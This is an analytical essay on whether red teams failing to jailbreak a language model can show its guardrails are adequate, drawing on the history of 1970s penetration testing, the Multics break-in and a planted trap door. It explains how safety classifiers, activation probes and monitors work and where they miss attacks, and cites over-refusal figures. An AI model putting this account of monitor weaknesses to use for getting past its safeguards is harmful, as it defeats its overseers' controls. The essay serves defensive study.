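# Can red teaming establish that AI model guardrails are adequate?

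## What guardrails are and how red teams test them

Red teaming means attacking a system, with authorization, to find its failures. Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use red teams to attack a model's guardrails. Guardrails are the measures that stop a deployed model from giving harmful help, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Red teams mostly try to jailbreak the model, which means finding a way of prompting it that gets past the guardrails. Red teaming descends from the penetration test, an authorized attempt to break into a computer system, which security specialists were already running in the early 1970s.

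When red teams fail to break a model's guardrails, developers and governments often cite the failure as evidence that the guardrails are good enough. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the guardrails of its model Claude Fable 5 and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Computer security specialists considered this kind of evidence half a century ago and came to distrust it. Whether that distrust should apply to language models depends partly on how guardrails work and on what a red team measures when it attacks them.

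### The path of a harmful request

Suppose a user asks Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) against a server program that thousands of companies run. Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk dual use. Authorized penetration testers and criminals both do it, and the text of a request rarely shows which of them is asking. Anthropic intends to block exploit development on the general-access model.

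The first guardrail is the model's own training, in which developers teach it to decline harmful requests, including disguised ones. The model has access to the whole conversation but cannot verify the user's purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports tests on clearly harmful prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. With no other guardrails running, 94.67% of the model's responses were harmless. It refused none of the benign prompts on sensitive subjects. In the consumer app, where standing instructions precede every conversation, the share of harmless responses rose to 99.53% and refusals of benign prompts rose to 0.34%.

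If the model starts to comply, classifiers may still stop it. These are smaller AI systems that read the traffic and decide whether to block it. To build one, Anthropic's staff write a "constitution" of plain-language rules about what is allowed, generate artificial examples from the rules, and train the classifier on those examples. The first version used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that some harmful exchanges look innocent when the input and output are read separately, so the company moved to a single "exchange" classifier that reads them together. In human red teaming, this cut successful jailbreaks by more than half, but it needed 50% more computing power.

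A cascade reduced the extra computation. A probe that needs very little computation screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Only exchanges that the probe flags go on to the larger classifier. The probe can raise many false alarms because each one only triggers a second check, which the user never notices. The full system adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the original, and in a month of real traffic on an earlier Claude model it refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Fable 5.1 uses the same arrangement for cybersecurity.

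OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar system for the company's flagship model. Activation classifiers pause an answer partway through while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. A fast topic classifier also scans conversations for biology and cybersecurity content and passes what it flags to a slower model, which classifies the response against a list of threats.

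Classifiers can miss harmful requests or block legitimate ones, sometimes because of something the user didn't type. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory.

Another model may still answer a blocked request. When a classifier fires on the exploit request, the system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and tells the user. Blocked requests about biology and chemistry go to Opus 5, while attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no answer. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives an attacker no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 would, since the classifiers fired consistently across its capability tests. That reasoning covers only requests that trigger a classifier, because any request the classifiers miss goes to Fable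 5.1, the stronger model.

The remaining layers work after the fact. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread across many requests. Reviewing the logs can reveal a pattern that no single exchange shows, but by then the user has the answers. In response to such patterns, OpenAI may put a suspicious account under stricter blocking, cut off its access to advanced capabilities, or ban it. The company calls this "a coarse tool", because honest security researchers can look suspicious too, and it plans for attackers who split a project among several accounts. Vetted professionals can also apply for looser guardrails, which gives attackers a reason to steal their accounts.

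### Missed harm and blocked work

When a developer makes a classifier's threshold stricter, the classifier catches more harmful requests but also blocks more legitimate ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably benign, which it calls a "safety margin", and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, the margin covered almost all biology requests. Two months later, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt benign uses and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks then fell by about 85%. A better classifier can thus reduce wrongful blocks while still catching its main targets, whereas moving the threshold on the same classifier reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

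SecureBio, an outside organization, measured how often GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrongly allowed or wrongly refused requests. The guarded version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. It allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%.

A model that refuses many requests is not necessarily safe. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones (r = −0.032). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of the harmless requests but complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones.

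The number of guardrails doesn't show how much protection they provide together. If two guardrails each miss one harmful request in twenty, together they miss one in four hundred, but only if their misses are independent. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that monitors tend to miss the same requests that the model fails to refuse, and that stacking monitors helps little. OpenAI trains its model's refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. Some guardrails may also add almost no protection. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a separate guard model cut the share of successful attacks from 0.74 to 0.03, while five of the six other defenses made no difference beyond the margin of error.

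### Kinds of jailbreak, kinds of attacker

Jailbreaks differ greatly in what they let an attacker do. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behavior, while a universal jailbreak is a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviors, so the attacker doesn't need a new one for each request. Anthropic adds a "minor" category for jailbreaks that reach only into the safety margin, where the unlocked help is unlikely to do damage.

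A jailbreak's breadth matters because serious harm usually takes many steps. OpenAI supposes that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help, so one harmful answer would not get them far. The draft severity scale that Anthropic is developing with other companies has four measures: a jailbreak's breadth, how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could get it. Both companies expect that their models have some universal jailbreaks, and aim to make them slow and expensive to find.

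How slow and expensive an attack is depends on the attacker. A threat model states who the attackers are, what they want, and what skill, time and money they have. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) puts the questions as "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" OpenAI's current threat models for biology distinguish a novice pursuing a known pathogen from an expert pursuing a new one, and they cover lone individuals, non-state groups, state programs and insiders. Guardrails that would stop the novice may do little against a state program. A clean result, meaning a test in which no attack succeeded, can therefore be interpreted only alongside a threat model.

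### What each kind of test reports

The simplest test is a fixed set of prompts. Testers send every prompt to the model, grade the responses, and report either the share of attacks that produced harmful help (the attack success rate) or the share that the model resisted. GPT-6 Astra resisted 91.5% of OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks when tested without the classifiers that run in production. These tests are easy to repeat, but their results are easy to misread. The share of prompts that a filter blocks is different from the share of attacks that fail, since a prompt that passes the filter may still get nothing harmful from the model. Grading can also go wrong. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the AI grader sometimes refused to grade responses, and counting those refusals as failed attacks would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points per defense.

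Real attackers do not stop at a fixed list, so red teams also use automated attack search, in which one AI model attacks another and adapts to its answers. Anthropic gives its automated attacker 400 calls to the guarded model and feedback on what the classifiers blocked, then uses a program to check whether the attacker achieved a concrete goal. OpenAI reports results by budget, and a model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This standard is much harsher than an average, because a model that resists 99% of attempts would pass a run of 100 independent attempts only about 37% of the time. Reports on these searches may also include the effort spent. OpenAI estimated 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialized AI chip) for one part of its search, not counting the computing used by the attacking models.

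In expert campaigns, the developer's own staff or outside firms try to break the guardrails, usually with the help of software. Their reports list hours spent, requests sent and jailbreaks found. For Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours, sent over 6,500 requests, and reported 11 candidate breaks and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic then reviewed the transcripts and judged that its policy permits the individual requests in all 11. OpenAI likewise applied its own tests of severity when it reported that four outside firms found no jailbreaks "that met these criteria". OpenAI gave those firms more feedback on blocking decisions than an ordinary user gets, which makes their failed attacks more informative than an ordinary user's.

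A bounty lets more people attack the model and pays them for successful attacks. SC Media, citing Anthropic's system card, reported that the public bounty on Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. These produced no universal jailbreak and two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks. The totals give little information about how the effort was distributed, since a few specialists could have worked for weeks or many people could have given up after an evening.

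Government institutes, chiefly CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, test some models before and after release. The public hears much of the results through the developer, and the wording can matter a lot. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote that the UK institute had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief testing window. Days later, Quartz reported the company's statement that thousands of hours of testing by the US government, the UK institute and others had found no universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the Quartz account would not learn how close the UK testers may have come.

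### Finding, comparing, certifying

OpenAI used red teaming in three ways for the release of GPT-6 Astra. The oldest is finding flaws to fix. OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and engineers added defenses against them. One reproducible attack is enough to prove that a flaw exists. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, defined AI red teaming this way, as a structured effort "to find flaws and vulnerabilities".

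Red teaming can also compare systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports 91.5% for Astra on cyber jailbreaks and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is biased against earlier GPT models because the attackers that wrote the prompts were built to beat them. OpenAI acknowledges this, and it drew half the prompts from an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training. A fairer set of prompts would reduce such flaws in test design.

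OpenAI makes a different kind of claim in the same announcement when it says that Astra's guardrails "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release", which certifies them as adequate. It based this judgment partly on red teams' failed attacks, but the claim also covers attackers no tester has met and methods no tester has tried. OpenAI was more cautious about its main alignment results for Astra, which concern the model's own conduct. A week after publishing them, it added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

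Hardly anyone doubts that red teams find flaws, or that a well-designed test can rank two systems. The dispute is over certification. If a red team with a known level of skill, access and time attacks a guarded model and every attack fails, what may a developer or a government conclude about the attacks the team did not try?

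## How computer security came to reject penetration tests as proof

### Different clearances on one machine

Through the early 1960s, a military computer usually served one user at a time. Secrets were fairly easy to protect because operators could run a classified job on its own and take whatever precautions the data called for. Time-sharing ended that isolation by holding several users' programs in memory at once and switching among them so fast that each user seemed to have the machine alone. Only the operating system, the program that controls all the others, kept each user's data separate. James Anderson, a consultant who worked on computer security for US intelligence agencies, wrote in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) that security had shifted from visible manual controls to "logical and intangible program controls".

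The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, and some with none, to use the same computer simultaneously, an arrangement called multilevel operation. Without it, some sites bought a separate computer for each application, some did classified work at night with the outside terminals disconnected, and some cleared every user for the most secret data on the machine. In the study's first volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), Anderson estimated that such workarounds cost the Air Force about $100 million a year. The commercial operating systems of the day could not make these workarounds unnecessary, because their designers had guarded only against accidents, such as a faulty program overwriting someone else's data. They had not planned for a legitimate user who deliberately wrote a program to take over the machine.

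In 1967, Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation and Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) presented the problem to other computer specialists at a conference. That year the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, convened a task force that produced what became known as the Ware report. The board expected a program of research, but Anderson later wrote that the members found nobody understood the problem well enough for that. Their 1970 report described the problem at length, defined its terms, and recommended less research than the board had hoped for. It treated security as a matter of designing the whole system, including people and procedures, and the members thought that software safeguards alone would not be enough. In 1972, Anderson and his colleagues complained that the report's criteria were necessary but not sufficient, so a system could meet all of them and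 still be insecure.

Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who commissioned Anderson's study, had read none of this at the time. Schell told Yost (2012), in *An Interview with Roger R. Schell, Ph.D*, that his own doubts went back to his work in the 1960s on SAGE, the computer network that ran American air defense and could launch nuclear-armed missiles at incoming bombers. Schell refused to sign a report arguing that the missiles were under safe control because people had to turn keys to launch them. The keys only sent a signal to a computer, which gave the launch command, so safety depended on a program. Schell did not believe anyone could read a program and vouch that it would do "this and only this".

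### The tiger teams

Schell finished a doctorate at MIT in 1971. Professors there had warned him against writing his thesis on computer security because it had no answers, but the Air Force then assigned him a computer security problem. The Pentagon's data center served the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which handled Top Secret files, and the Air Staff, which handled Secret ones. The data center wanted to serve both from one General Electric computer, and the Air Force had already hired Anderson to find out whether that would be safe. Anderson did much of the work alone, by trying to break in, and he took Schell along to learn.

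The experts who did this work were called tiger teams. In *Computer Security*, Schell (1979) described several cases he had taken part in. In each, the team logged in as a legitimate user with access to a small part of the system and tried to reach the rest. On an IBM 370 that held sensitive information about Air Force purchasing, the team obtained every time-sharing user's password and left no trace. The Pentagon's General Electric system ran the GCOS operating system, and the manufacturer had advertised its security. The team found flaws there too, including one that gave access to the passwords.

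After each break-in, some people found a reason to expect that the next system would be secure. Some advocates argued that government designers took security more seriously and would have avoided such flaws. An organization that processed intelligence data then put substantial effort into fixing the GCOS operating system. The tiger team got around the fixes and gained access to everything on the machine, as well as classified information on other computers in its network. Next, the military chose GCOS for a major command and control system, and advocates pointed out that the contract required multilevel security. A long evaluation found flaws so deep that the evaluators judged the computer "not only insecure but insecurable".

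In every case that Schell worked on, the team found serious weaknesses within hours or days. The sample is small and comes from his own work, but the systems weren't easy targets, since someone had proposed each one as secure enough for sensitive data. The record is hard to use for judging penetration testing, though, because the tiger teams always succeeded and nobody had yet needed to decide what it would mean if they failed.

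### The Anderson panel's verdict

The break-ins settled what the Pentagon could not safely do. To work out what it could do, Schell assembled a panel of ten specialists from universities, contractors and the NSA, under the chairmanship of the computer architect Edward Glaser. Anderson served as its secretary and wrote the report. The panel worked from February to September 1972 and met six times. (Forty years later Schell remembered it as dragging on for a couple of years, so on dates the documents are a better guide than the interview.)

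The panel called the value of tiger teams "questionable". The outcome of a test depended heavily on the team's skill and experience. If the team found flaws and the owner fixed them, nobody could be sure that there were no others. If the team found none, Anderson wrote, one could say only that "the security state of the system is unknown". The panel added that no known tiger team had failed so far, and took this as a sign that the systems of the day were weak.

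The panel had no clean test result to consider, but it ruled in advance that one would not count as evidence of security. It reasoned that because the systems had no consistent security design, testers could not tell when they had covered everything. In the panel's view, no testing method then known could show when a system had become secure.

The panel also called it "futile" to pursue multilevel security by patching known faults in existing systems without a better technical foundation. It estimated that someone who knew a typical commercial system could find and exploit a flaw with a month's work or less, for under $3,000 including computer time. Even if the owner had repaired every known flaw without introducing new ones, an attacker would need only about three months and $8,000. For comparison, the panel cited a large system whose owners had recently made more than 250 changes to the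 operating system after a successful break-in. Making and testing the changes took 10 to 15 person-years. On those figures, the defenders spent at least 40 times as much labor on one round of repairs as an attacker would need to get past them.

The panel estimated the $8,000 by assuming that at least one undetected flaw would remain. It assumed this because nobody had a systematic way to analyze and test an operating system's security, or to know when a system had become secure. Even if the estimate were ten times too low, the attacker would still spend less than the defender.

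The panel allowed that an owner might repair an operating system by rewriting whole portions of it to give it a sounder structure, and it recommended a study of whether this was feasible for widely used systems. But it ruled out adding security to a finished product piece by piece. An operating system constantly acts on behalf of its users, fetching their files and running their programs, and an attacker can try to misuse any of those services. A separate security package cannot control what the operating system does internally. Designers therefore had to build the controls in from the start, and the panel proposed a way to do this.

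### A mechanism small enough to check

The proposal modeled a computer as a set of subjects, such as users and the programs that run for them, and objects, such as files and devices. A table lists whether each subject may read, change or run each object. A reference monitor checks every attempted access against the table. The panel set three conditions for the hardware and software that do this checking and gave a reason for each.

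The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because an attacker who can alter it can make it approve anything. It must run on every access. If some programs are exempt from the checks, security also depends on those programs, and they have to meet the same standards as the mechanism. The mechanism must also be small enough for "analysis and tests, the completeness of which can be assured". Everything else relies on it working correctly in all cases, and unless someone can establish that it does, there are no grounds for certifying the system.

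The panel's approach differed from the tiger teams' in its size condition. The panel objected to tests whose coverage nobody could state, not to testing itself. It wanted to shrink the part of the system that mattered for security until evaluators could cover all of it.

Anderson used the conditions to explain why GCOS could not pass. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check did not run on every access. Even if the operating system itself counted as the checking mechanism, it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. The panel thought the successful penetrations were enough to show that the mechanism could be tampered with. An evaluator could establish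 the first two failures by reading about the system's structure, without attacking it, and they would have remained failures even if no tiger team had broken in.

Certifying a system under this scheme takes two steps. First, someone writes a precise model of the rules and proves that a system obeying it is secure. Then someone shows that the actual hardware and software correspond to the model. The panel acknowledged that it was assuming the computer correctly identifies each user, guards and locks protect the equipment, nobody can tap the communication lines, and the hardware works.

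The panel's members were much surer of the problem than of this solution. Schell had proposed the idea under the name "security kernel", meaning a working implementation of a reference monitor. He told Yost that when he presented it at a small workshop in Princeton, some of the experts treated it like a proposal for perpetual motion and others thought he was only describing an operating system. The panel discussed other approaches, including very thorough testing of the paths through a program, which one member knew from work on missile targeting, but nobody developed any of them into a rival plan. The kernel got into the report "by default", in Schell's words, and most of the panel signed without being convinced that it would work.

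By Schell's account, Anderson and others had given up on testing and patching before they had anything to replace it, and they accepted the kernel because the alternative was a report with no recommendation. If he is right, the 1972 report did not reject penetration tests as proof in order to promote the kernels it also endorsed, which makes the rejection more credible.

### Multics: the best design available

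The hardest case for the panel's view was Multics, a time-sharing system whose builders at MIT had taken security seriously from the beginning. They planned it as a public utility, like electricity, that strangers and even enemies would share. Honeywell, which sold Multics commercially, advertised it in a full-page newspaper ad as safe for a company's most sensitive data. Multics was the best candidate for certification among existing systems, and the Pentagon's data center wanted to know whether it could be certified.

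Paul Karger, an Air Force lieutenant, and Schell published their evaluation in 1974. The work took, on average, less than half of one person's time. They set out to find one flaw in each of three places: the hardware, the software, and the procedures staff used to run the system. A single working flaw of any kind would rule out certification, so they did not need a complete list and did not claim to have one. Schell recalled that the team worked out its attacks on a government-owned Multics in Rome, New York, and then moved them to MIT's machine, which ran a more current version. At MIT the team had an ordinary paid account.

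The team found vulnerabilities in all three places. For the hardware, they wrote 22 tests that repeatedly probed the security features over 1,100 hours of operation, in case a component failed and let something through. This work exposed a design flaw that let a program bypass an access check. In the software, they found several implementation mistakes, one of which, Schell later explained, came from a shortcut programmers had taken to make the system faster. Using these flaws, the team retrieved a large university's encrypted password list and broke the encryption. Multics also kept a protected record of who had accessed what, which included the team's intrusions until the team edited the record to remove them.

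Karger and Schell concluded that Multics was "not certifiably secure" and that the Air Force could not use it for multilevel work open to uncleared users. They also judged its security design significantly better than that of other systems of the time. They thought it was acceptable where every user held at least a Secret clearance, and a good base for building a certifiable system.

The same study ranked Multics above its rivals and still refused to certify it, because the two judgments rested on different evidence. The attacks did little to separate the systems, since GCOS, IBM's system and Multics all fell to a modest effort. The ranking came from studying how the systems worked and what kind of flaws they had. In GCOS the flaws were part of the structure, and evaluators had declared the system beyond practical repair. The structure of Multics was mostly sound. Its hardware took part in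 checking access to every segment of stored information, and its flaws were errors programmers had made in carrying out a good plan. Someone could tell from the two designs which system was better without knowing how many flaws remained in either.

Anderson had equated certifying a system with being convinced that it was secure, and a careful evaluator could not have been convinced that Multics was. The code on which its security depended was spread through a large operating system, so it failed the size condition. It would have failed that condition even if the team's part-time search had found nothing, so the verdict could have been the same.

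Honeywell's managers first said the team would fail, then said the next version would fix everything. Yost reports Schell's account of how they changed their minds. A Honeywell vice president came to the Air Force base with his staff and the system's administrator. Karger printed one visitor's password from MIT's machine. The administrator suggested that the team had found it in the trash, so Schell invited him to change his own password, write down the new one and hand it to the vice president. Karger printed that one too. Critics accused Schell of staging a drama instead of doing science, and he admitted to some staging. Honeywell agreed to pay half the cost of adding multilevel controls to Multics, and the Pentagon's research agency paid the other half.

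The demonstration is a fair example of what the participants thought penetration could do, which was to embarrass a vendor into action and show a skeptical general that the danger was real. The controls funded as a result also answered an objection to building security in. Honeywell's engineers had predicted that they would make every job take four times as long, but in 1979 Schell put the actual loss of performance at under 1 percent.

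Honeywell brought out a new Multics computer on which it had corrected every implementation error that the tiger team reported. The team visited the company's plant in Phoenix and broke in again, through a flaw that the corrections had created. This contradicted the 1972 panel's generous assumption that repairs introduce no new holes.

### Trap doors

The flaws described so far were accidents, but during the Multics work the team also planted a deliberate one. It was a trap door, a hidden piece of code that skips the normal security checks for anyone who knows how to activate it. After getting into the computer files of Honeywell, the manufacturer, the team added the trap door to the master copy of Multics. It took up fewer than 10 instructions out of 100,000 and could be activated only with a password. Honeywell then unknowingly shipped it to every Multics installation. According to Schell,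 the company could not find the trap door even after learning that it existed and how it worked.

A penetration test has almost no chance of finding a trap door like this. Testers often find accidental flaws by doing something unusual, but code with a trap door works normally until it receives the trigger. The tester doesn't know what the trigger is or where to enter it. If it is a string of eight letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and trying one every second would take about 6,600 years.

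The idea was older than Multics. Schell said the developers of SAGE had employed only programmers with security clearances because a disloyal one could plant something in the software. He also repeated a story he had not witnessed, about a project at McDonnell Douglas in the late 1960s. In that story, Anderson and his colleagues kept breaking into a system whose owners kept fixing the "last bug". In the final round, the testers installed a trap door to show the sponsors that no amount of penetration testing would have revealed it.

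Anderson wrote in 1972 that there was no evidence of anyone maliciously planting a trap door in commercial system software, but he thought it would be easy because computer centers installed manufacturers' updates without question. The threat made sense for the Air Force, whose opponent was the Soviet Union, though a private company might reasonably have worried about it less. The argument against penetration tests holds even without trap doors, because the teams already had trouble with honest mistakes in the code. Trap doors make the argument much stronger because an enemy designs them to evade testers.

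### What remained of penetration testing

By the late 1970s Schell had reason to fear that the lesson was being forgotten. The Air Force had ordered an end to his security program in August 1976, before its full prototype was finished. His 1979 essay, subtitled "the Achilles' heel of the electronic Air Force?", was partly an appeal to restart the program, and its claims for the kernel should be read with that in mind. In a section headed "futility of evaluation by penetration", he wrote that the Air Force had in a sense been lucky that its computers were so easy to break into. He expected the greater danger to come when tiger teams began to fail, because people would then find it plausible that the computers were secure.

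Schell compared this to the German faith in the Enigma cipher machine during the Second World War. The Germans knew of no way to break Enigma and treated it as safe, while the British read their messages. They kept trusting it even when Allied forces seemed to know where their submarines were. Schell complained that Air Force officials were now asking for proof that an enemy had exploited their computers before they would spend money on the problem, even though a competent spy would avoid leaving such proof.

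Much of the essay's case against penetrate and patch was practical. New testers tended to find new holes even after earlier teams had found all they could. Junior people with no special expertise consistently broke in when assigned to try. Attackers could perfect a method on a similar computer elsewhere, as Schell's own team had done. Flaws usually came from oversights in a difficult design, so the fixes were likely to contain oversights too. A tester could in principle try every possible program, but Schell wrote that on any substantial computer the sun would burn out first. These are an experienced practitioner's generalizations, and he gave no counts to back them, though the Multics story supports several.

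Clark Weissman, a member of Anderson's panel, was less dismissive of penetration tests. At the System Development Corporation, a defense contractor, he developed the flaw hypothesis method. Testers study a system's documents and code, list the flaws they suspect, rank them, test the most promising, and then look for flaws similar to the ones they confirm. The panel had complained that penetration testing depended on individual talent, and this method reduced that dependence. It was still a way of finding flaws, and the list could omit any that the testers didn't think of.

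Hebbard, Grosso and colleagues took a similarly practical view in *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, after breaking into a university's time-sharing system. They described penetration testing as a cost-effective way to improve systems until new designs such as the security kernel became available, and they stressed how much the testers learned from it. Schell would have disputed the cost-effectiveness, at least for military secrets, because he thought each round of patching achieved little when an enemy needed only one remaining hole. A university that wanted to keep students out of one another's files could reasonably value the same work more highly. Neither Weissman nor the Michigan team claimed that a failed attack proved a system secure, so they and their critics agreed on that point.

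Meanwhile, a team at the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor, had built a working kernel. It ran on a small commercial computer, the PDP-11/45, in 1974 and had about 1,000 instructions, less than a hundredth the size of GCOS. The team verified the underlying model mathematically, but relied more on careful engineering and extensive testing than on formal proof to check that the program matched the model. Later projects and the Orange Book, the US government's evaluation criteria of the 1980s, tried to close this gap.

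A tiger team attacked this kernel and failed to get in. The 1972 panel had ruled on this kind of clean result before anyone had seen one. Schell mentioned it "in passing", in one sentence, without recording who had attacked the kernel or for how long, although he was trying to save a canceled program and might have been expected to emphasize the test. He based his case on the model and on the small size of the program that implemented it.

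## The argument that failed attacks cannot show security

The 1972 panel formed its view of clean results after a run of successful break-ins, but its reasoning applies to any system. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To call a system secure is to claim that every attack in a vast set would fail.
2. A test tries only a few of those attacks.
3. The untried attacks may differ from the ones that failed.
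4. A real attacker needs only one success and chooses where to look for it.
5. So a clean result does not establish that the system is secure.

The conclusion would follow even without the premise about the attacker. If security is a claim about every attack, and an untried attack may turn out differently, then a few failed attacks cannot establish it. The premise about the attacker addresses the objection that the remaining flaws must be rare and therefore harmless. If a calculator gets one multiplication in a billion wrong, hardly any user will notice. An equally rare flaw in a lock matters more, because a burglar will look for it and can use it repeatedly once he finds it.

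### From bugs to break-ins

The best-known form of the argument concerns ordinary programming errors, not attacks. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Dijkstra (1970) described a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and each multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of these multiplications in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for. Testing a sample could miss entire classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

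People often quote that line without Dijkstra's condition that the mechanism is treated as a black box, which testers know only by its inputs and outputs. His remedy was to look inside and reason from the structure. In *Structured programming* he went further, saying that a proof that a program is correct should depend only on the program's text. The Anderson panel applied the same remedy to security when it demanded a mechanism small enough to analyze completely.

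Security writers extended the argument to systems that face an attacker. Irvine, in *Security*, observed that developers ordinarily test what a system will do, whereas security depends on what it will not do. Her example was a trap door that opens to one eight-character name and password, which a tester working from outside could rule out only by trying 10³⁸ combinations. She then adapted Dijkstra's remark about bugs, writing that testing can show that a system contains malicious code but never that it contains none.

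An opponent also changes which flaws matter. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, quotes two standard statements of this idea in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016). In their textbook, Charles and Shari Pfleeger tell defenders to expect an intruder to use "any available means of penetration". The computer scientist Fred Schneider wrote that a secure system must defend against all possible attacks, including ones the defender doesn't know about. Herley notes that Schneider's sentence can only be a definition, since no observation could contradict it.

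### Testing the premises

Schneider's definition is far stricter than anything AI developers claim for their guardrails. Anthropic and OpenAI both expect some universal jailbreaks to exist, so an argument that guardrails are not secure in this sense does not refute anything they claim. But the argument also works against more modest claims, such as the claim that no novice could get past the guardrails with a month's work. There are still far more prompts a novice could type in a month than a red team will try, so the other premises apply as before.

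The premise that a test tries only a few of the possible attacks is false for small systems. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on Dijkstra's line, points out that trying every input proves a function correct if it accepts only finitely many. A circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 pairs of inputs to check, which would take a few seconds at the speed of Dijkstra's machine.

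Language models accept far too many possible prompts to test them all. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments could receive 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts just 100 of these units long, and real prompts can be much longer. The essay also notes that tests at least prove the absence of bugs for the inputs tested. This doesn't quite hold for a language model, because developers usually run models with some randomness, so a model that refuses a prompt once may answer it on another try.

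Testers don't need to try everything if they know that the untried cases resemble the tried ones. If they know that a function's graph is a straight line, two correct points prove the whole line correct. Dijkstra used mathematical induction to prove things about loops, the parts of a program that repeat. He showed that if a property holds after some number of repetitions, it also holds after one more, which covers any number of repetitions. In both examples, a few checks are enough to cover infinitely many cases. But the checks alone can't show that the graph is straight or that each repetition follows the same rule, so testers have to learn that by studying the mechanism.

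Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that red teams lack this knowledge about language models. Even simple software has too many paths to test them all, so an estimate of its overall reliability depends on an assumption about how errors are distributed among the untested paths, which the tests cannot confirm. Spelda and Stritecky see the same difficulty in predicting a model's future answers from a sample of its past ones. Jailbreaks strengthen their case because they show that a model can refuse a request in one form and grant it in another, so a refusal of one version is weak evidence about the rest. Researchers may eventually understand models well enough to identify which prompts a model treats alike, and a few tests would then provide much stronger evidence.

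The premise about the attacker is the easiest to overstate. Herley quotes the Pfleegers' claim that attackers "can (and will) use any means they can" and replies that, as few people would deny, much of what can happen never does. He says he has used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. One password proves very little, but the general point is sound. Attackers have limited time and knowledge, and many will give up or look for an easier target, so a defense can be useful even if it wouldn't stop someone with unlimited patience.

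The premises show that a clean result doesn't prove that a system is secure, but they leave open how much evidence it provides. People often take the conclusion to say more than this. Taken literally, Anderson's statement that a clean result leaves a system's security unknown would mean that a system that had resisted experts for ten years was no more likely to be secure than one that nobody had ever attacked, which the premises don't support. A lecturer at the University of Washington told students that Dijkstra's observation is accurate "but largely immaterial", because the purpose of testing is to build confidence, even for safety-critical software.

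Irvine also allowed for this, writing that the assurance gained from a penetration test is directly proportional to the testers' expertise. Neither quantity has a standard unit of measurement, but she was surely right that an expert's failure means more than a beginner's. A failed attack is evidence of security to the extent that the same attack would probably have worked on a weak system. By that standard, the tiger team's failure against the MITRE kernel might have been strong evidence, but Schell recorded too little about the attempt for anyone to tell.

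### Claims that no evidence can refute

Herley begins his paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* with a familiar asymmetry. A breach shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because a breach may not have happened yet. Herley argues that this is also a problem for critics who call a system insecure, because if no observation can show that the system is secure, none can refute their claim. For example, a prediction that an attacker will guess a six-character password could come true any day, but unless it has a deadline, no number of years without a correct guess can prove it wrong.

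So a single jailbreak would refute a developer's claim that a model's guardrails are secure, whereas nothing could refute a critic's claim that they are insecure. Herley follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought a theory was weaker if no conceivable event could refute it. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) gives a mathematical example. It describes a model in which every encryption scheme is breakable and an attack becomes more likely to be found the longer people search, at a rate that differs for each scheme. Any broken scheme then confirms the model, and any unbroken scheme can be explained by saying that people haven't searched for long enough. Bernstein, a cryptographer, could not see how to derive a testable prediction from the model.

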